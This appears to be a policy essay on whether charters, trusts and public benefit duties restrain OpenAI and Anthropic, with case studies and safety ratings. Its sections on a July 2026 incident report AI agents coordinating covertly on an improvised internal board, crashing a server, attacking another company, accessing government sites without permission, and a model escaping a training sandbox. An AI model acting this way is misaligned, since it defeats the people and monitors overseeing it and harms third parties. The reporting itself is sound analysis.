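Suppose another developer shows OpenAI good evidence that it has a 60% chance of building AGI within 18 months. OpenAI's own researchers agree with the estimate and consider the developer careful, but OpenAI's directors decide to keep competing. Whether anyone could make them stop depends on which document contains OpenAI's promise not to compete in this situation.

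If OpenAI's promise to help a competing developer appears only on a web page, probably nobody could enforce it. The other developer has no contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI can delete the page. A state might argue under consumer law that OpenAI misled the public by advertising a promise it did not intend to keep. The state could perhaps win a penalty or a correction, but a judge would be unlikely to order OpenAI to help a competitor on that basis.

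OpenAI's agreement with California gives the state a somewhat better case, because the agreement says the Charter describes the principles the company will use. Bonta could argue that this statement is untrue if the company ignores the Charter when it matters most. OpenAI could reply that it agreed only to publish the document. The company itself did not sign the agreement, and changes to the Charter do not require the 21 days' notice that some other changes do. A state that wants to enforce the promise should have the company sign a clause saying it "shall comply" with the promise, and should require notice as soon as any developer appears to meet the test.

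A clause in the company's certificate would bind the directors directly, but OpenAI's certificate has no such clause. If the clause were part of the article that states the mission, the company would also need the Foundation's approval to change it, and the Foundation would have to give California notice before agreeing. Stockholders could sue to enforce the clause, but few would want to, since winning would mean the company had to give up the race. The Foundation would be more likely to enforce it because it could replace the company's directors. If the Foundation did nothing, the attorneys general could ask whether its own directors had failed in their duty to the mission.

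A trust deed would work less directly, because it would bind the trustees and not the company. It could instruct trustees who held the voting shares to remove any director who refused to honor the promise, and let a named enforcer sue trustees who did not act. But the replacement directors would still have a PBC director's duty to weigh stockholders' interests, and they might also decide to keep competing. The promise would therefore be most secure if it were written into both documents, with the certificate setting the directors' duty and the deed giving someone outside the company a reason to enforce it.

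Even then, a judge would have to interpret vague terms. The Charter does not explain who decides whether a project is "value-aligned", or how much help counts as assisting. The April 2025 letter suggested that OpenAI could offer another American developer its computing power, staff and intellectual property. It also urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI considered any of its competitors mission-aligned. If OpenAI can decide that none are, the promise never takes effect. A workable clause would let an independent panel decide whether a project qualifies, specify what OpenAI must hand over, and require an assessment of the leading developers perhaps twice a year. Lawyers would also have to check that antitrust law allows competitors to make such an arrangement.

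### Companies that foundations and trusts already control

Supporters of mission structures can point to large, successful companies that foundations or trusts control. Fried and Reiter examined how closely these companies resemble AI developers. They compared a few companies in detail, so their work can show how an arrangement succeeds or fails, but not whether foundation-controlled companies generally perform better or last longer than others.

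Fried and Reiter group Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia together. A body with a mission controls each company, but there are no outside investors whose profits that body could sacrifice. Novo Nordisk and The Hershey Company do have outside investors, but Fried and Reiter argue that the mission of the controlling foundation or trust fits closely with those investors' interests, so a severe conflict can't arise. A foundation that owns a drug company presumably wants it to develop and sell good drugs, and the dividends pay for the foundation's grants.

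OpenAI and Anthropic differ from both groups because they raise billions of dollars from investors and let people other than those investors decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company with this combination, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever kept control of operations and finances. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years. In July 2021, the board decided over Unilever's objections to announce that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

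Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor got involved. The independent directors and Unilever faced each other in three legal proceedings. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors harmed the investors and also brought about the opposite of what they themselves wanted.

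They see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman. The attempt nearly wiped out the investors and ended with Altman back in charge, all but one of the original directors gone, and many of the most safety-minded researchers eventually leaving to start possible competitors. Altman's return was clearly a defeat for the directors, but the researchers' departure may not have been bad for OpenAI's mission, which is for AGI to benefit humanity whoever builds it.

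Two failures are not enough to establish a general risk, and Ben & Jerry's also had two decades without a public breakdown. Its directors may even have had too little power. They could announce a boycott, but Unilever's control of the business let it reverse the result. That supports giving guardians authority over a complete decision, such as whether to release a model, more than it supports giving them none. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

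Novo Nordisk's experience therefore applies only partly to AI developers. It shows that outside shareholders will invest in a company that a foundation controls, but not that they will keep investing if the foundation blocks the company's most profitable product, which an AI developer's guardians may have to do. Developers' need for capital makes blocking a product harder, since guardians who frightened investors could quickly leave a company short of money. Investors have kept funding OpenAI and Anthropic, but they have not yet seen either company's guardians impose a very large loss. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, and the developers founded since 2023 have so far been consistent with that prediction.

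### Rigidity, accountability and competition

One objection to all these designs is that rules written today may not suit the AI of ten years from now. Altman defends flexibility on these grounds in his principles, writing that OpenAI must be ready to change its positions as it learns more. The promise to stop and assist, for example, is easier to apply when one project leads than when several are close together.

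However, rules that are easy to change can also become outdated. OpenAI said it would review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated the document for 17 months. The framework still did not reflect that OpenAI had two separate boards, or that the safety committee could stop a release. The campaigners mostly wanted to make the directors' duty and the means of enforcing it permanent, and these should become outdated more slowly than technical thresholds. A company can put the duty and its enforcement in its certificate and leave test procedures in a document that its safety committee can update.

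Entrenched guardians are a more serious concern. Fried and Reiter describe them as "agents without principals", because they choose their own successors and nobody can pay them according to how well they serve humanity. An investor override makes them somewhat accountable, but to the people whose interests they may have to oppose. A better answer, proposed in the April 2025 letter, is to let attorneys general, fellow directors and people with a special interest take disloyal guardians to court. Lawsuits work better against guardians who neglect the mission than against those who pursue it sincerely but badly. For the latter, fixed terms and outside appointments would probably help more.

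The objection about competition is the hardest to answer. Gad Weiss of New York University told Lawfare that society could benefit if better terms for investors let OpenAI attract more money and talent and build AGI in a way it otherwise couldn't. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that Anthropic's stronger focus on its mission has reduced its strategic flexibility. Fried and Reiter add that if only one or two developers have guardians, competitors will rush to take the opportunities those developers give up.

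The Not for Private Gain campaigners replied that OpenAI's structure was supposed to put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that its charitable purpose was not to win market share. They also argued that the public had little reason to prefer OpenAI to its competitors except that a charity controlled it, so its success would matter less to the public if it gave up that control to compete better. If the aim was for an American company to reach AGI before a Chinese one, they added, OpenAI could help another American developer.

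This is a good answer to the legal question, because a charity's directors cannot give up its purpose for a stronger market position. But it does not really answer Fried and Reiter's question of whether the public is safer when one developer holds back and the others do not. That depends on what the others do with the extra time and customers, which no certificate or trust deed at OpenAI can control. The promise to stop and assist was an attempt to address this, since it would have removed one competitor and put its resources behind a careful one.

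## Whether corporate form has restrained AI developers' conduct

A stronger certificate of incorporation or trust deed is worth drafting only if a company's legal form changes its conduct. Since 2023, boards, committees and trustees with a duty to a mission have had several chances to make OpenAI or Anthropic give up something valuable. Observers disagree about whether corporate safeguards failed, worked with a state's help, or hardly mattered.

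### Three judgments

*OpenAI Report Card* takes the harshest view, arguing that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits and that a year of its behavior has proved this. It reasons that the directors who sit on both boards have conflicting incentives, since they have to protect the mission while seeking a higher valuation for the company. The best evidence for this view is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's worst known failure. It came nine months after the restructuring and was a failure of safety and security, which *Not For Private Gain* points out was the one area where the nonprofit kept full control.

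Bonta and Jennings took the more hopeful view that corporate safeguards can work when a state backs them, and they had reason to think so because they negotiated the conditions. The more cautious Not For Private Gain campaigners regret the restructuring, but they think the safeguards the states preserved are now more important than ever, and they welcome evidence that the safety committee has used its power to delay models.

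Others think law, money and people matter more than a company's form. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the attack had "shattered the premise" that existing safety practices were sufficient, and called for a congressional investigation. Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) blamed the lack of legally binding standards. Such standards would apply to a developer whether or not a charity controlled it. The argument about money and people relies mostly on events at OpenAI in November 2023.

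### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on its own, as the company's legal form allowed. The directors did not answer to investors and needed only a majority vote. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified that they had little trust in him.

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, said that a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened, Piedmont Exedra reported. He added that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. On that account, the directors were doing their job when they dismissed Altman.

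OpenAI's directors could not make their firing of Altman last, because most of the staff threatened to leave. One former employee who had worked on safety testified that she had seen Altman's return as the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. A board's legal power to enforce the mission is of little use if the people who care about safety think that using it will destroy the organization.

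The episode still suggests that corporate form matters. Directors elected by investors would probably never have tried to remove a successful chief executive over his candor. OpenAI's form allowed its board to try, but the outcome depended on the company's investors and employees.

### The safety committee before and after the July attack

The Safety and Security Committee was a weak check when OpenAI created it in May 2024. Altman sat on it with three other directors, and its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards and then send recommendations to the full board, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder reported that OpenAI turned it into an independent body under Zico Kolter later that year, with the power to delay a release.

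Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial is the best evidence that a mission body has changed what a developer did. Besides the two delays the committee formally requested, he said its questions before final review had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. But he did not say publicly when or why the committee used its powers. If the two delays came before October 2025, they cannot be credited to the states' agreements, because the committee already had the power to request them. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respected the committee, or that the delays were short and did the company little harm.

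The July attack was a harder test, and OpenAI's employees made the important decisions. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board inside the company's systems since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, without running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

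Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these events. The committee's members failed if they knew and let the tests continue, but if they did not know, their power was useless because nobody had to report to them. The campaigners found no sign that the committee had its own staff who might have noticed. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organization. His testimony suggests the nonprofit did not expect to supervise tests closely, whatever the agreements allowed.

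That summer, OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks. *OpenAI Report Card* places the breakup just before the attack, but OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places it afterward. The breakup may therefore have had nothing to do with the attack.

The committee was more visible after the attack. When OpenAI (2026) announced the attack, it wrote that the committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on new security controls, which were slowing research. OpenAI did not say that the committee had ordered any of those controls.

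### The pauses of August and September 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The document explains the pause at length but does not mention the safety committee.

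An internal policy may have mattered more than corporate form. On 7 August, OpenAI found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune (2026). Any company can adopt such a policy, with or without a charity in control.

OpenAI paused a second time after another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in internet address filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. It stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, according to its November document *Managing frontier AI risk*. By then it was monitoring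 all internal uses of its models that involved tools, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported.

During the pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee has the power to make such release decisions, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained this one. She told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and researchers were worried about unauthorized behavior. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the wider changes. He said OpenAI had moved 5% to 10% of its computing power from training toward safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

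These accounts suggest that managers made both decisions, though the committee may have pressed them in private. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions may also have helped, because it protects directors from investors who object to the cost. But managers had other reasons to slow down. California and a senator had each opened an investigation, and employees were resigning. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A break in training may therefore have cost less than usual.

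Anthropic, which also has a mission body, chose in August not to slow down and said it did not need to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not just attacked another company on that scale, which explains the difference better than anything in the two companies' charters.

### Anthropic's trust and the Pentagon

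Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly by choosing directors, and a cautious director can change a decision without the public hearing about it, so the trust's influence is hard to see from outside. Its clearest public record is on appointments, and it is mixed, because the trust has filled most of its board seats but was slow to replace Jay Kreps. It is unclear whether the trustees have ever opposed the company's managers over a model or a contract.

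Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most expensive known case of a developer keeping to a principle. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

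Amodei publicly defended Anthropic's limits, and the refusal looks like a decision he and his colleagues made. The company's status as a public benefit corporation gave its directors a ready defense if stockholders complained about the lost revenue. But directors of ordinary companies turn down contracts too, and can usually justify doing so by citing the company's reputation or its ability to keep staff. The trust might have made it harder for investors to force Anthropic to back down, but there is no clear evidence that any investor tried.

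Other developers' behavior also makes it hard to credit legal form with restraining conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all four relaxed those bans between 2024 and 2026, though only two of them have a body charged with protecting the company's mission. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the safety committee reviewed the contract.

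Anthropic's refusal also left much of the military's conduct outside the company's control. When asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use was within the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

None of these cases is a clear example of a mission body forcing an expensive decision on unwilling managers and making it last, though Kolter's two delays come closest. This is too little evidence to say that corporate safeguards work, but calling them "discredited" is also too strong, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safeguard was used in the July attack. The view that people and money matter more than corporate form fits the cases best. It is less clear that law works better than corporate form, since California's and Delaware's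 powers did not prevent the attack either.

### Ratings of developers with and without mission structures

Ratings allow a broader comparison than a few crises do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

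| Developer | Mission body | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Governance grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2.67 | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | None | 2.08 | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | None | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | None known | 1.12 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None known | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | None | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
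| DeepSeek | None known | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | None known | Not rated | 0.33 | F |

The two developers with mission bodies came first and second in both editions. In summer 2026 they averaged 2.47, and the other seven averaged 0.93. But Google DeepMind, a division of an ordinary company, was only 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 1.68 points ahead of Mistral. The gap between DeepMind and Mistral, neither of which has a mission body, was therefore larger than the 1.54-point gap between the two groups' averages.

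The comparison is partly circular, because one of the four governance indicators is the company's structure and mandate, so a developer can score well for having a trust. That can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic and OpenAI also matched or beat Google DeepMind's grade in each of the other five areas. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives, whereas OpenAI has a committee with that power on paper.

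The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's C grade for governance therefore doesn't reflect the attack, which is the biggest test of its structure so far.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked only at written policies. It scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

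Anthropic's lead was especially large for having an executive responsible for risk, where it scored 75% and the median company scored zero. A company can appoint such an officer without a trust or a charity, so even this advantage does not depend on legal form. Stelling and colleagues caution that their scores measure commitments on paper, which may differ from what a company does. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so it can be hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

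Even if the scores measured conduct perfectly, they could not show that mission structures cause better conduct. Only two of the rated companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a mission body, and Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI. Founders who worry about AI risk are more likely to set up a trust, and also more likely to write a detailed safety policy and hire people who take it seriously, so their beliefs could explain both the structure and the conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic also have more money for safety research than most of the companies near the bottom of the ratings, and they face more public scrutiny.

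A better test would follow one company as its structure changed, but the obvious candidates, xAI and OpenAI, are poor ones. xAI's score fell sharply in the period when it became part of SpaceX, but the company had dropped its public benefit status almost two years earlier. OpenAI's score barely changed between the two editions, but both appeared after its recapitalization.

Promises to pause are a more useful comparison, because keeping them could require a large sacrifice. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some said they would now pause only if competitors did. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation did not prevent this, and their companies ended up in much the same position as Google and Meta. OpenAI did pause in August 2026, so companies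 that weaken their promises do not always act with less restraint.

### Whether a court has enforced a public benefit duty

In May 2025, the campaigners against OpenAI's restructuring knew of no case in which a court had enforced a Delaware public benefit corporation's duty to its public benefit. It is unclear whether any court has done so since. The two best-known lawsuits against OpenAI, Musk's and Bonta's, do not test that duty.

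The OpenAI Foundation holds far more than the 2% of the company required for such a suit, so it could sue the company's directors by itself. It has little reason to, because it can replace them and nine of its own 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trust probably can't sue, because it owns a single share with no claim on profits, which is neither 2% of the company nor worth $2 million. Amazon and Google own enough of Anthropic to sue, but they profit from its growth.

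Anthropic's employees may be the most likely people to sue, because some long-serving ones probably own the $2 million of stock that plaintiffs have needed since the company's listing.

Suppose Anthropic's board released a model against the advice of its safety staff, and an employee sued. The employee would find it hard to win. The directors could show that they had read the advice, had no personal conflict, and thought the revenue would pay for more safety research. That would probably be enough under Delaware's loose standard for directors of public benefit corporations. OpenAI's certificate forbids directors from considering investors' profits in safety decisions, so a stockholder there could instead try to prove the much narrower claim that they had considered those profits at all.

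### Evidence of changed confidence

The best evidence that people have lost confidence in corporate safeguards would be a survey that asked the same people before and after the restructuring or the July attack. Letters and testimony usually show what a person thinks at one moment, and many are about the danger of AI rather than the legal form of the companies building it.

Siddiqui linked OpenAI's more cautious tone in September 2026 to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. The same week, three Anthropic researchers said publicly that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Anthropic has the highest governance grade, and its structure has not removed their fears, but they were not necessarily criticizing it.

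At Musk's trial, a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Schizer each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). All three were helping Musk's case, and Schizer was answering questions based on facts that Musk's side still had to prove. The former employee also said that xAI, which has no mission body, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

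The clearest evidence of distrust is in officials' letters. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry after reading OpenAI's investigation of the attack. He called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Greg Casar sent OpenAI questions and received an answer on 31 August. In a second letter, published by his office, he called that answer "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted. Casar was less satisfied after hearing the company's explanation, which is closer to a change of mind than most of the other evidence.

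Federal regulators have scrutinized both OpenAI and Anthropic, regardless of their corporate structures. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies in October 2026.

The expert reviewers for the 2026 safety index thought the weakened promises to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They were judging companies' voluntary policies, and they still gave Anthropic a B for governance.

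Commentators have made broader claims with less support. During the trial, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that the testimony showed how hard it was for any AI leader to claim the moral high ground. That may be right, but it is a reporter's interpretation of the testimony and does not measure what the public or the industry believed.

Investors were the only group whose confidence could be measured by a price. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's stock because a PBC has to consider more than shareholders' interests. The shares sold above the expected range in November, but nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company without the trust.
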